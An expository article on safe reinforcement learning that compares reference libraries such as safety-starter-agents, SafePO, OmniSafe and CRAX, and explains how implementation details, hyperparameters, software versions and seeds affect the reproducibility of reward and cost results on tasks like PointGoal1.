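# Reference Libraries for Safe Reinforcement Learning and the Reproducibility of Results

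## Safe reinforcement learning, and what it means to reproduce a result

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records harm or the danger of it. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost under a limit that a person has chosen. The usual example is a robot that works near people. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, adds power grids and software that answers questions about medical emergencies.

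Researchers in safe reinforcement learning evaluate a new algorithm by training agents with it on standard simulated tasks and comparing their reward and cost with those of established algorithms, called baselines. These results depend on code, and a paper's equations specify only part of what the code does. Many researchers therefore take their baselines from shared collections of code (reference libraries) such as safety-starter-agents, SafePO and OmniSafe. Whether this makes results reproducible depends on what determines a result.

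### A robot, a goal and eight hazards

PointGoal1 is a small navigation task from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. The release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), presented the suite as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints during training. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor suite, which includes the task under the same name.

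A simple robot called Point moves on a flat floor, using one actuator to turn and another to drive forwards or backwards. It has to reach a goal, which moves to a new random place each time the robot gets there. The floor also has eight hazards, which are circles the robot can drive through. The environment is everything outside the agent (the floor, the physics, the goal, the hazards and the scoring rules). According to the task description in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, each attempt, or episode, lasts 1,000 time steps, and the environment places the objects at random.

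At each step, the robot earns a reward proportional to how much closer it has moved to the goal, and loses reward if it has moved away. It gets a bonus for reaching the goal. The cost is 1 for a step inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. The policy, the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, is here a neural network. It takes in 60 numbers (48 distance readings for the goal, the hazards and a vase, plus 12 readings of the robot's own motion) and outputs two, one for each actuator.

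Hitting the vase adds no cost, so a policy that knocks it over in every episode counts as perfectly safe. The cost function covers only what its designer chose to include. Some critics conclude that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply with the conjecture that prohibitions probably carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

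### The objective

The usual formal description of such a task is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a reward function, one or more cost functions, and a limit on each cost. With a single cost, the problem reads:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

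Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected total reward per episode, J_C(π) is its expected total cost per episode, and d is the cost limit. Most published comparisons set d at 25. In PointGoal1, that allows the robot to be inside hazards for an average of 25 of the 1,000 steps in an episode (2.5%).

The limit applies to the average cost per episode. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth averages 20 per episode, which is within the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter constraints that must hold at every step, such as a torque limit on a robot arm, where one breach can ruin the hardware. The main comparisons between libraries use the average.

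This definition leaves open whether to discount reward and cost. Ray and colleagues add them up over the episode without discounting. Ji and colleagues, like Kushwaha and colleagues, apply a discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. At a factor of 0.99, the value in SafePO's settings, a step inside a hazard halfway through the episode counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Yet the costs Ji and colleagues report, some in the hundreds per episode, are undiscounted. The programmer has to decide whether the algorithm tries to keep the discounted or the undiscounted cost under 25.

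### How the algorithms work

Most safe algorithms build on TRPO or PPO, neither of which accounts for cost. Both collect a batch of experience with the current policy, estimate which actions turned out better than expected, and make those actions more likely. Changing the policy too much at once is risky, because the batch only shows how the old policy performed. TRPO solves a small optimisation problem at every update to find the best new policy within a set distance of the old one. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that this is slow on large tasks.

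PPO achieves a similar restraint with less computation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. With the common setting of 0.2, pushing the ratio above 1.2 or below 0.8 brings no further gain in the objective. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not prevent one, so programmers often add other limits.

The simplest way to account for cost is to subtract a fixed multiple of it from the reward as a penalty and train as usual. Ray and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, nobody can work out beforehand which multiple corresponds to a given safety requirement. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything. Second, a fixed multiple does nothing to keep the agent safe while it is still learning. More refined methods penalize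 only cost above the limit, or adjust the penalty during training.

Lagrangian methods train the agent on reward minus λ times cost, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is adjusted during training. It rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag apply this method to PPO and TRPO. Because λ responds only after the cost has changed, the cost can swing above and below the limit with both algorithms. The PID Lagrangian method also adjusts λ according to the current size and trend of the violation, which reduced the swings in experiments by Ji and colleagues.

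Another family of algorithms builds the cost limit into each policy update. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proposed CPO in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Each new policy must stay close to the old one and keep its estimated cost within the limit. They proved that the policy nearly satisfies the constraint at every iteration. But practical code has to approximate the quantities in that update, and Ji and colleagues warn that the approximations sometimes produce a bad step. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) proposed PCPO in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*. It first updates the policy to improve the reward, then moves it to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint.

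State augmentation changes what the agent observes. *OmniSafe* (2023), the paper on the library of that name, cites one such method, Sauté RL. In PointGoal1, the robot would begin each episode with a budget of 25 as an additional input, and each step inside a hazard would reduce it by one. The policy could then take a short cut through a hazard when it has 20 left but avoid the same short cut when it has 1 left. Sauté RL aims for what its title calls "almost surely safe" behaviour, which means staying within the budget in practically every episode, whereas a CMDP limit applies only to the average across episodes.

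### Four things behind one number

A reported result depends on the algorithm, its implementation, the hyperparameters and the environment, but a results table often names only the algorithm and the task. The algorithm is the procedure that a paper sets out in equations and pseudocode. An implementation is a particular program that carries out that procedure, including every choice the paper left open. Ray and colleagues' PPO, for example, relies on early stopping, while other programs called PPO use other safeguards. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the batch size. The environment supplies the states, the reward and the cost.

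Ji and colleagues' results for PointGoal1 show the effect of the choice of algorithm. All the implementations come from SafePO, and the limit is 25.

| Algorithm | Treatment of cost | Reward | Cost | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 26.32 | 48.20 | no |
| PPO-Lag | price | 12.46 | 37.62 | no |
| TRPO-Lag | price | 18.99 | 22.87 | yes |
| PID Lagrangian | price | 8.15 | 26.31 | no |
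| RCPO | price | 13.90 | 24.66 | yes |
| CPO | constrained update | 20.52 | 27.44 | no |
| PCPO | constrained update | 18.79 | 20.48 | yes |
| CUP | constrained update | 11.99 | 18.15 | yes |
| FOCOPS | constrained update | 14.77 | 32.95 | no |

Replacing the Point robot with Car, a wheeled robot, while keeping everything else the same lowers the cost of SafePO's PPO-Lag from 37.62, a failure, to 9.84, a comfortable pass. A task can also change while keeping its name. Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical models of Point and Car to stop them from oscillating, so the robot in today's PointGoal1 differs from the one that Ray and colleagues used.

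The evidence on hyperparameters is less exact, but Ji and colleagues are clear that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to them. The Lagrange multiplier oscillates if it adjusts too fast, and training suffers if it adjusts too slowly. The cost limit is also a hyperparameter. The code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* defines the task's reward, eight hazards and random layout, but not a cost limit. Ray and colleagues deliberately left that number to the human designer.

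The remaining factor is the implementation. Ji and colleagues compared SafePO's PPO-Lag with the one in safety-starter-agents, OpenAI's older library. On PointGoal1, SafePO's version finished at 1.50 times the cost limit and earned 47% of plain PPO's reward, while the older version finished at 0.77 times the limit and earned 66%. In three of the ten tasks compared, one version stayed within the limit and the other exceeded it. SafePO's version was the one that stayed within the limit in one of those three, a task with a hopping robot.

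These figures call for some caution because they rest on ten evaluation iterations and about three seeds (the numbers that start the random generator), with no measure of spread. Chance may explain part of the gap, and different default settings may explain another part. Either way, a reader cannot tell whether PPO-Lag is safe on PointGoal1 from the algorithm's name alone.

### Reproduction and replication

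The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) proposes general definitions of both terms. Reproducibility means obtaining consistent results with the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data.

Reproducing a PPO-Lag result in safe reinforcement learning means running the original code again with the same settings on the same task and comparing the outcome with the published numbers. Replicating it means writing PPO-Lag afresh, or moving to a different setup, and checking for the same finding. If a reproduction fails, the likely causes are an unreported setting, a changed software version or an unlucky seed. If a replication fails although the original code still gives the original numbers, the finding may depend on that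 code rather than on the algorithm. Shared libraries help with reproduction. They help less with replication, because two papers that take PPO-Lag from the same library also share any mistake in it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Changing the seed blurs this distinction a little, because a reinforcement learning program generates its own data, so a run with a new seed combines old code with new data. Under the committee's standard, results agree if they are consistent given the uncertainty inherent in the system. A rerun of PointGoal1 should therefore fall within the range that different seeds produce, but it need not match to the second decimal.

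Older papers need careful reading because fields have used the two words differently. A 2018 review by Barba, cited by the National Academies, found that some fields used them interchangeably, some used them as above, and some reversed them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer science, adopted the reversed meanings in 2016 for the badges it attached to articles. A computer scientist who wrote around that time that a result had been "reproduced" may have meant that another team obtained it with entirely new code.

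### Why a cost limit makes matching harder

Reproducing a result in ordinary reinforcement learning mainly means matching the reward. In safe reinforcement learning the cost must match too, and agreement on one is little evidence of agreement on the other. For CPO on PointGoal1, the older library's version reached 81% of plain PPO's reward and SafePO's reached 78%, which most people would call a match, but their costs were 1.99 and 1.10 times the limit.

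Lagrangian methods use the measured cost to set the penalty weight, which affects everything the agent learns afterwards. An error in recording cost therefore changes the policy as well as the reported results. Ray and colleagues also recommend measuring the average cost per step over the whole training run, because an agent that ends up safe may have caused considerable harm while learning. Two programs can produce the same final policy and still differ on this measure.

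Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it, whatever their rewards. This rule is sensible for safety, but it turns small differences in cost near the limit into large differences in rank. Results tend to gather there because avoiding hazards usually reduces reward, so a good policy tends to incur about as much cost as the limit allows, and a Lagrangian method lowers the penalty on cost whenever cost falls below the limit. Of the eight constrained algorithms in the table, four finished within 10% of the limit of 25. CPO earned the highest reward of the eight but exceeded the limit by 2.44, equivalent to fewer than three steps inside a hazard in a thousand-step episode, so TRPO-Lag ranks first among the compliant algorithms.

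## What the libraries contain and how they are built

The two versions of PPO-Lag that differed on PointGoal1 came from safety-starter-agents and SafePO, which separate teams started about three years apart. Several other libraries have appeared since 2019, and they differ in which algorithms they contain, what software they run on and whether anyone still maintains them.

### From safety-starter-agents to CRAX

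OpenAI released safety-starter-agents with Safety Gym so that others could reproduce its experiments and build on them. The code runs on TensorFlow 1, the first major version of Google's machine learning software. SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, a summary of the repository, lists PPO, TRPO, PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and CPO, along with experimental versions of SAC, an algorithm that learns from old experience as well as new. OpenAI designed the code to make these algorithms easy to compare, rather than to make any one learn as fast as possible. It has since archived the repository and does not expect to update it.

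Sven Gronauer wrote RL-Safety-Algorithms to accompany Bullet-Safety-Gym, his own suite of simulated tasks. His technical report, *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, gives baseline results for five algorithms. Gronauer explains in *RL-Safety-Algorithms* that the code works with any environment that follows OpenAI's Gym interface. It spreads the work over many processor cores using MPI, a standard for passing messages between processes. The repository has only seven commits (recorded changes) and no numbered releases, so a paper that takes a baseline from it has no version number to cite.

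PKU-Alignment, a research team at Peking University, created the SafePO repository in June 2022. SafePO contains 16 algorithms, some for tasks in which several agents act together. A May 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to 20 March 2024.

Other teams built libraries for narrower purposes. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) is a toolkit for autonomous driving, and its algorithms include Recovery RL and an off-policy Lagrangian method. *GUARD* (2023) combines eight safe algorithms with a set of robot tasks that users can customise.

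OmniSafe, also from PKU-Alignment, has the widest range. Its README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, registers 32 safe algorithms:

- 13 on-policy algorithms, which learn only from experience that the current policy has just collected
- 6 off-policy algorithms, which also reuse older experience
- 4 model-based algorithms, which learn to predict the environment and plan with those predictions
- 3 offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed dataset
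- 6 algorithms that change the problem itself, such as PPO and TRPO with a Sauté budget

The 2023 version of *OmniSafe* includes LA-MBDA and SMBPO in its table of implemented algorithms, but both are unticked on the later README's checklist. Anyone planning to use a particular baseline should therefore check the code as well as the paper.

In early 2025, RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / omnisafe* counted 189 commits, the latest about four months old. In July 2026 PKU-Alignment still listed OmniSafe and SafePO among its main projects, with about 1,100 and 415 stars, though stars measure interest rather than maintenance. On the same page, the team describes its focus as the alignment of large language models, which may explain why SafePO had not changed in more than a year.

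The newest library, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), reimplements seven safe methods in JAX, software that compiles numerical Python code to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The seven are PPO-Lag, the PID Lagrangian method, Sauté RL, FOCOPS, P3O (which raises a penalty while the policy violates the limit), CRPO (which alternates between improving reward and reducing cost) and a version of PPO that subtracts the cost from the reward. CRAX also includes plain PPO as a reference and supports SAC with and without a Lagrange multiplier. It does not include CPO, PCPO or TRPO-Lag, so a researcher who needs one of those baselines has to write it or use another library.

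CRAX also supplies eight tasks of its own, each at three levels of difficulty, and eight robot bodies. Four tasks (Goal, Circle, Push and Velocity) are based on Safety-Gymnasium, and the other four are new. In Height, for example, a humanoid robot has to move forward under a low ceiling, and in Lift a spider-like robot has to walk with certain legs off the ground, one more at each level. The agent can observe distance readings or camera images. The simulator, MJX, is a version of the MuJoCo physics engine that runs on a GPU. It does not yet support every kind of collision that ordinary MuJoCo does, which limits the scenarios CRAX can simulate.

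| Library | Started | Software base | Safe algorithms | Latest recorded state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety-starter-agents | 2019 | TensorFlow 1 | PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, CPO, experimental SAC-Lagrangian | archived |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | by 2022 | Python with MPI | includes CPO | seven commits, no releases |
| SafePO | 2022 | PyTorch | 16 algorithms in total | last change March 2024 |
| OmniSafe | 2022 | PyTorch | 32 | last change about October 2024, as of early 2025 |
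| CRAX | 2026 | JAX | 7, plus SAC-Lagrangian | too new to judge |

### One training run through OmniSafe

To train PPO-Lag on PointGoal1 with OmniSafe, the user writes a few lines of code that name the algorithm and the task, then call a function to start the training. *OmniSafe* describes the process that follows as a cycle.

The cycle starts with the vectorised environments, which are several copies of PointGoal1 running side by side, so the policy can choose an action for every copy in one calculation. Each copy returns an observation, a reward, a cost and a signal showing whether the episode has ended.

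The data then passes through environment wrappers, small pieces of code that modify the environment's output. One wrapper starts a new episode when the old one ends, and another enforces a time limit. Others rescale the observations, and optionally the reward and cost, to a range that suits a neural network.

The adapter collects experience. In OmniSafe (2023), the on-policy adapter passes each observation to the agent's networks, which return an action, its log-probability, and estimates of future reward and cost. The adapter stores all of this in a buffer. If an episode terminates, the adapter sets the future reward and cost to zero. If a time limit or the end of the batch cuts the episode short, it uses the networks' estimates, because the agent would have continued to earn reward and incur cost.

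Next, the learner uses the buffer to update the policy. PPO-Lag and CPO differ in this step. Finally, the action wrapper converts the new policy's outputs into commands the robot can carry out, and the cycle repeats. With several processes, each runs its own cycle, and they regularly synchronise what they have learned.

The log records the total reward, total cost and length of each completed episode. It uses the original reward and cost even if a wrapper has rescaled them for training. If it recorded the rescaled cost, a policy whose true cost was far above the limit of 25 could appear to comply. The log omits any episode that the end of a batch cuts short. With one environment and a batch of 2,048 steps, for example, PointGoal1 adds two complete episodes to the log, and the episode averages exclude the last 48 steps.

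### Turning a limit into a budget

Sauté RL gives the agent a safety budget as an extra observation. OmniSafe can add this budget to PPO without changing PPO's learning code, because a different adapter does the work. The Sauté adapter in OmniSafe (2023) tracks the remaining share of the budget, z, as follows:

$$b = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{(1-\gamma)\,T}, \qquad z_0 = 1, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t/b}{\gamma}$$

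Here d is the budget the user sets, T is the maximum length of an episode, γ is a discount factor and c_t is the cost at step t. The first formula converts d into a discounted budget, b. The adapter appends z to the observation, so the policy for PointGoal1 receives 61 numbers instead of 60. The agent gets its normal reward until z falls to zero or below, after which the adapter replaces the reward with a fixed value of zero or less for the rest of the episode. z returns to 1 at the start of the next episode. PPO maximises this modified reward as it would any other.

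The choice of γ greatly changes the behaviour the formula permits. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, setting γ just below 1 makes b close to 25, so each step inside a hazard uses about a twenty-fifth of the budget. (A value of exactly 1 makes the formula divide by zero.) With γ at 0.99, b is only 2.5, so three steps inside a hazard at the start of an episode exhaust the budget. But dividing by γ also makes z grow at every step outside a hazard, so a robot that avoids hazards for the first 370 steps could spend the remaining 630 inside them without running out.

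The adapter also stops with an error if the user tries to rescale the reward or the cost. A rescaled cost would use up the budget at the wrong rate.

### Modules or single files

OmniSafe's modular design means a change like this takes little code, since the Sauté adapter contains only what is new and inherits the rest. It also makes the algorithm harder to read. The Sauté adapter inherits its data-collection loop from the on-policy adapter, which builds on the online adapter, whose file imports the wrappers from another. A reader who wants to know exactly which cost reaches the learner has to trace it through all of these files.

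SafePO puts each algorithm in a single file. PKU-Alignment's *Safe Policy Optimization* acknowledges that this sacrifices inheritance and makes the code less simple, but argues that users can understand an algorithm without searching the whole library. *GUARD* also keeps its algorithms independent of one another. A researcher who wants to test a new rule for adjusting the Lagrange multiplier, for example, can copy the PPO-Lag file and edit a few lines, and anyone can compare the two files to see what changed. Testing the same idea across many algorithms is easier in a modular library if those algorithms share the relevant code.

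The two styles also lead to different errors. In OmniSafe, an error in the on-policy adapter affects every algorithm that uses it, so comparisons within the library may look consistent even though all the results are wrong. Correcting the adapter fixes all of these algorithms at once. In SafePO, a programmer may have to make the same correction in many files. If they miss the CPO file, a later comparison between PPO-Lag and CPO will partly measure the effect of the correction.

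PKU-Alignment takes some precautions against errors in shared code. According to OmniSafe's *Features* page, at least two reviewers must approve a change before it enters the main version, and automated tests execute 97% of the code. The page gives a figure of 91% for SafePO and none for safety-starter-agents or RL-Safety-Algorithms. High coverage does not show that the code matches the equations in the original papers.

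### What a repeat run needs

The benchmark script in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* shows how much someone needs to know, besides the code, to repeat a run. The script trains 20 algorithms on six locomotion tasks with five seeds (0, 5, 10, 15 and 20), for a total of 600 runs. By default, each run lasts 10 million steps, in 500 batches of 20,000. A comment in the script gives a batch size of 2,048 for repeating the shorter runs of about one million steps.

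The script leaves most hyperparameters at the library's defaults, so it will train with different settings if a later version changes any of those defaults. A configuration file that lists every value avoids this problem, and OmniSafe can start a run directly from such a file.

Results can also depend on software versions. OmniSafe requires Python 3.8 or later and PyTorch 1.10 or later, so two people can meet the requirements with quite different software. Pinning means recording the exact version of each package, including OmniSafe itself. The release notes for OmniSafe 0.1.0, from March 2023, list bug fixes and updated benchmark results, so results from before and after that release may differ.

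Even with the same seed and versions, results can depend on the machine. The script's comments recommend a CPU for users who want to match the published results, because PKU-Alignment tested its on-policy algorithms on CPUs. SourcePulse similarly warns that results from safety-starter-agents may not repeat exactly on a different computer.

Raw logs and saved policies help when a repeat run disagrees with the original. With the logs, another researcher can recompute the averages and see how much cost the agent incurred during training. With a saved policy, they can measure reward and cost again without retraining, which helps separate training problems from evaluation problems. OmniSafe saves both, but its example evaluates a saved policy for only one episode, so a user who wants to estimate the average cost needs to increase the number of episodes.

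The script is an imperfect record. One task appears in it as SafetyHopper but in the results table as SafetyHopperVelocity-v1. The script also leaves out the eight navigation tasks in that table, including PointGoal1. The instructions are to edit a file called experiment_grid.py but to run run_experiment_grid.py. An experienced user could work around these problems, though perhaps not in the way the original team did.

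### How a library decays

A library can stop working even if nobody changes it, because the software it depends on may change. *OmniSafe* points out that safety-starter-agents relies on TensorFlow 1, which has been deprecated for years, meaning its developers no longer recommend or support it. *SafeRL-Kit* cited the same problem in 2022 as one reason for a new toolkit.

The tasks have a similar weakness. OpenAI states that Safety Gym depends heavily on mujoco-py, a package that connects Python to the MuJoCo physics engine and that OpenAI no longer develops. OpenAI tested Safety Gym on macOS Mojave and Ubuntu 16.04, which are both now old. To rerun the original PPO-Lag on the original PointGoal1, a researcher has to find versions of Python, TensorFlow, mujoco-py and MuJoCo that still work together.

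Users had trouble with this even before all of these parts became obsolete. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/safety-starter-agents issues and pull requests* includes a report that the program could not find a file it needed for MPI. Another user asked OpenAI for an environment file listing the required packages. Both issues remained open. Jiaming Ji, a core developer of OmniSafe, later used the same page to suggest OmniSafe as an alternative.

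Moving to a newer library solves the installation problem but changes the experiment. A PyTorch version of PPO-Lag is a new program, so running it is replication. Preserving the old software avoids this change. Docker, for example, packages a program with the software it needs. The *Features* page lists Docker support for OmniSafe, but not for SafePO, RL-Safety-Algorithms or safety-starter-agents.

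The newer libraries are ageing as well. PKU-Alignment tests OmniSafe on Python 3.8, 3.9 and 3.10, but Python's developers have ended support for the first two. OmniSafe and SafePO both use the Safety-Gymnasium suite for their tasks. Ji and colleagues have published 12 releases of the suite, but by mid-2026 its repository had not changed in more than a year.

### Speed

Faster code lets researchers repeat an experiment with more seeds and settings. OmniSafe's *Efficiency* compares four libraries on PointGoal1. PKU-Alignment measured the average time for a batch of 20,000 steps, including the policy update, with a small network (two layers of 64 units) and a large one (two layers of 1,024).

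| Library | PPO-Lag, small network | PPO-Lag, large network | CPO, small network | CPO, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety-starter-agents | 51.64 s | 63.99 s | 50.70 s | 83.09 s |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 46.25 s | 107.50 s | 47.24 s | 134.12 s |
| SafePO | 15.91 s | 20.84 s | 16.50 s | 19.72 s |
| OmniSafe | 10.59 s | 14.02 s | 10.06 s | 12.28 s |

For PPO-Lag with the small network, OmniSafe was about five times as fast as safety-starter-agents and 1.5 times as fast as SafePO. At these speeds, a run of 500 batches would take about an hour and a half in OmniSafe and just over seven hours in safety-starter-agents. Actual training may take longer, because PKU-Alignment limited each update to one pass over the data to keep the comparison consistent.

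These are the developers' own measurements, and they partly reflect differences in hardware use. OmniSafe and SafePO ran on a GPU with ten copies of the environment, and OmniSafe also trained two agents in parallel. The two older libraries support neither GPUs nor vectorised environments. A user who follows the advice to run OmniSafe on a CPU to match its published results loses part of this advantage.

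CRAX also runs the simulation on the GPU. Tomilin and colleagues claim that training is up to 200 times faster than with comparable CPU-based benchmarks. In their detailed comparison with Safety-Gymnasium, they measured simulation speed on three tasks, using the same computer for both. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with few copies of the environment, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX kept getting faster with thousands of copies and peaked at about 340,000 steps per second on one task and about a million on the other two. Its peak speeds were 25 to 180 times those of Safety-Gymnasium.

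The gain for a whole research project may be nearer the lower end of that range. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation on a single GPU in two weeks and estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium, about 25 times as long. The gain also depends on the algorithm, since SAC and its Lagrangian version ran at about a third the speed of their on-policy counterparts.

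## How implementations of the same base algorithm come to differ

PPO-Lag adds a penalty on cost to PPO, so two implementations of it can differ in the PPO code alone. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* sets out PPO in fewer than ten lines of pseudocode, but the original implementation, in the OpenAI Baselines library, does many things that the pseudocode omits. Most of the evidence on how much such additions matter comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where reward is the only measure of performance.

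### One PPO update

After collecting a batch of steps, the program compares what happened with the predictions of a second network, the value network, which estimates future reward. This gives each action an advantage, which is positive if the action did better than predicted. The program then adjusts the weights of the policy network, θ, to increase the clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t\hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

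Here Â_t is the advantage of the action at step t, r_t is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, ε is the clipping threshold (usually 0.2), and the outer symbol is an average over the batch. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 and its ratio has reached 1.5. The first term is 3 and the second is 2.4, so the minimum is 2.4, and raising the ratio further does not increase it. With an advantage of −2 at the same ratio, the minimum is the unclipped −3, so maximizing the objective still lowers the action's probability.

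One policy update consists of many gradient steps. The default configuration in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk et al., 2020) makes 320 of them, in ten passes over a batch of 2,048 environment steps with minibatches of 64. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) points out that clipping has no influence on the first gradient step, because every ratio starts at 1. A large first step can therefore carry the policy well past the clipping threshold. How far the policy moves depends on the optimiser and its settings as well as on the objective.

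### Choices the equation leaves open

**Observation normalisation** is the first step in the calculation. The program keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each input, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and often clips the result to between -10 and 10. The written objective stays the same, but both probabilities in its ratio now depend on the rescaled inputs. Anyone who saves the policy also has to save these statistics, since the same weights would produce different actions without them.

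**Reward scaling** changes the advantages. Baselines keeps a running discounted sum of rewards and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum. It then clips the result, usually at 5 or 10. Because the standard deviation shifts during training, reaching the same goal can earn a different scaled reward early in a run than late in it.

**Advantage normalisation** subtracts the mean advantage of a minibatch and divides by the standard deviation. This can reverse the direction of an update. If three actions have advantages of 1, 2 and 6, the objective without normalisation makes all three more likely. After normalisation, the advantages are about −0.9, −0.5 and 1.4, so the update makes the first two less likely.

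**Value-loss clipping** affects the value network. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* trains that network on the squared difference between its estimate V and a target. Baselines uses a different loss:

$$L^V = \max\left[(V - V_{\mathrm{target}})^2,\; \left(\mathrm{clip}(V,\, V_{\mathrm{old}}-\epsilon,\, V_{\mathrm{old}}+\epsilon) - V_{\mathrm{target}}\right)^2\right]$$

If the old estimate is 10, the target is 12 and ε is 0.2, the network stops learning from that state once its estimate passes 10.2. If all rewards were a hundred times smaller, the estimate could go from 0.10 to 0.12 without reaching the clip. The effect of value clipping therefore depends on how the program scales rewards. The value loss is not part of the clipped objective, but it still affects the policy because the value network supplies the advantages for the next batch.

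Gradient clipping limits the size of each update. Baselines computes the combined norm of the policy and value networks' gradients and scales both down if the norm exceeds 0.5, so a large error in the value network can also shrink the policy's update.

**Weight initialisation** determines the first old policy, the denominator of the ratio. Many programs start the policy's last layer with very small weights, so the robot's average action is initially close to zero whatever it observes. **Learning-rate decay** reduces the step size during training, so later updates move the policy less even though ε has not changed.

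**Early stopping** ends an update before the planned number of passes. The program estimates the KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and skips the remaining passes if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Ray and colleagues' PPO uses this safeguard, while the original pseudocode always completes a fixed number of passes. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* also tests a penalty on KL divergence as an alternative to clipping. This variant doubles the penalty weight if the divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target and halves it if it falls below the target divided by 1.5. On seven simulated robot tasks, it scored at most 0.74, compared with 0.82 for clipping, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

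Implementations differ even in how they clip. Some use 1/(1+ε) as the lower bound instead of 1−ε. Andrychowicz and colleagues chose this bound because it is more symmetric. The two bounds are close at ε = 0.2 (0.83 and 0.80) but further apart at ε = 0.5 (0.67 and 0.50).

### Three versions of TRPO

Researchers showed that such differences matter before they knew which ones were responsible. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) compared three public versions of TRPO with the same hyperparameters. They trained each version five times, for two million steps, on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah.

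On Hopper, the original TRPO code earned an average reward of 2,674, the rllab library's version 1,303, and the Baselines version 2,828. On HalfCheetah, the same three programs earned 1,939, 834 and 205, so the Baselines version was the best on one robot and the worst on the other. A researcher whose new method earns 1,000 on HalfCheetah could report a clear win over TRPO or a clear loss to it, depending on which program they downloaded.

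The programs still differed in ways the shared hyperparameters did not cover, such as the optimiser for the value network. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) later noted that Henderson and colleagues did not establish which details caused the gaps.

In the same paper, Henderson and colleagues ran one TRPO program ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. That p-value is somewhat suspect because the test covered the entire training curve, and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) reports the same statistic to four decimal places. The papers share several authors, so they appear to describe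 the same experiment. On Hopper, Islam and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.18). They also noticed that several well-known codebases included a routine for finding the best random seed.

Using the same seed in two programs does not remove this problem. Each program draws random numbers in its own order, so seed 5 in one library does not correspond to any seed in another. A single program may also have several random number generators. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the seed separately for Python, the numerical library NumPy and PyTorch, and warns that PyTorch's deterministic setting may not cover every operation.

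### Separating PPO from its additions

Engstrom and colleagues suspected that differences in code, rather than the clipped objective most people credited, explained PPO's reputation for earning more reward than TRPO. They found nine additions in Baselines' PPO that the PPO paper barely mentions or omits, and that the corresponding TRPO code lacked. They first tested four of them (value-loss clipping, reward scaling, initialisation and learning-rate decay) in all 16 combinations on two robots. The last three each had a marked effect, and PPO needed all of them to reach its highest reward.

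They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without the additions, using at least 80 agents for each average.

| Task | PPO, with additions | PPO, without | TRPO, with additions | TRPO, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 2,791 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,043 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 1,030 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the additions and TRPO without them, and PPO earns more reward on all three tasks. But when neither algorithm has the additions, the two are close on Walker2d and Hopper, with overlapping 95% intervals. On Humanoid, PPO is ahead when neither has the additions and well behind when both do. The additions raised TRPO's reward on Humanoid by 76%, far more than switching algorithms did.

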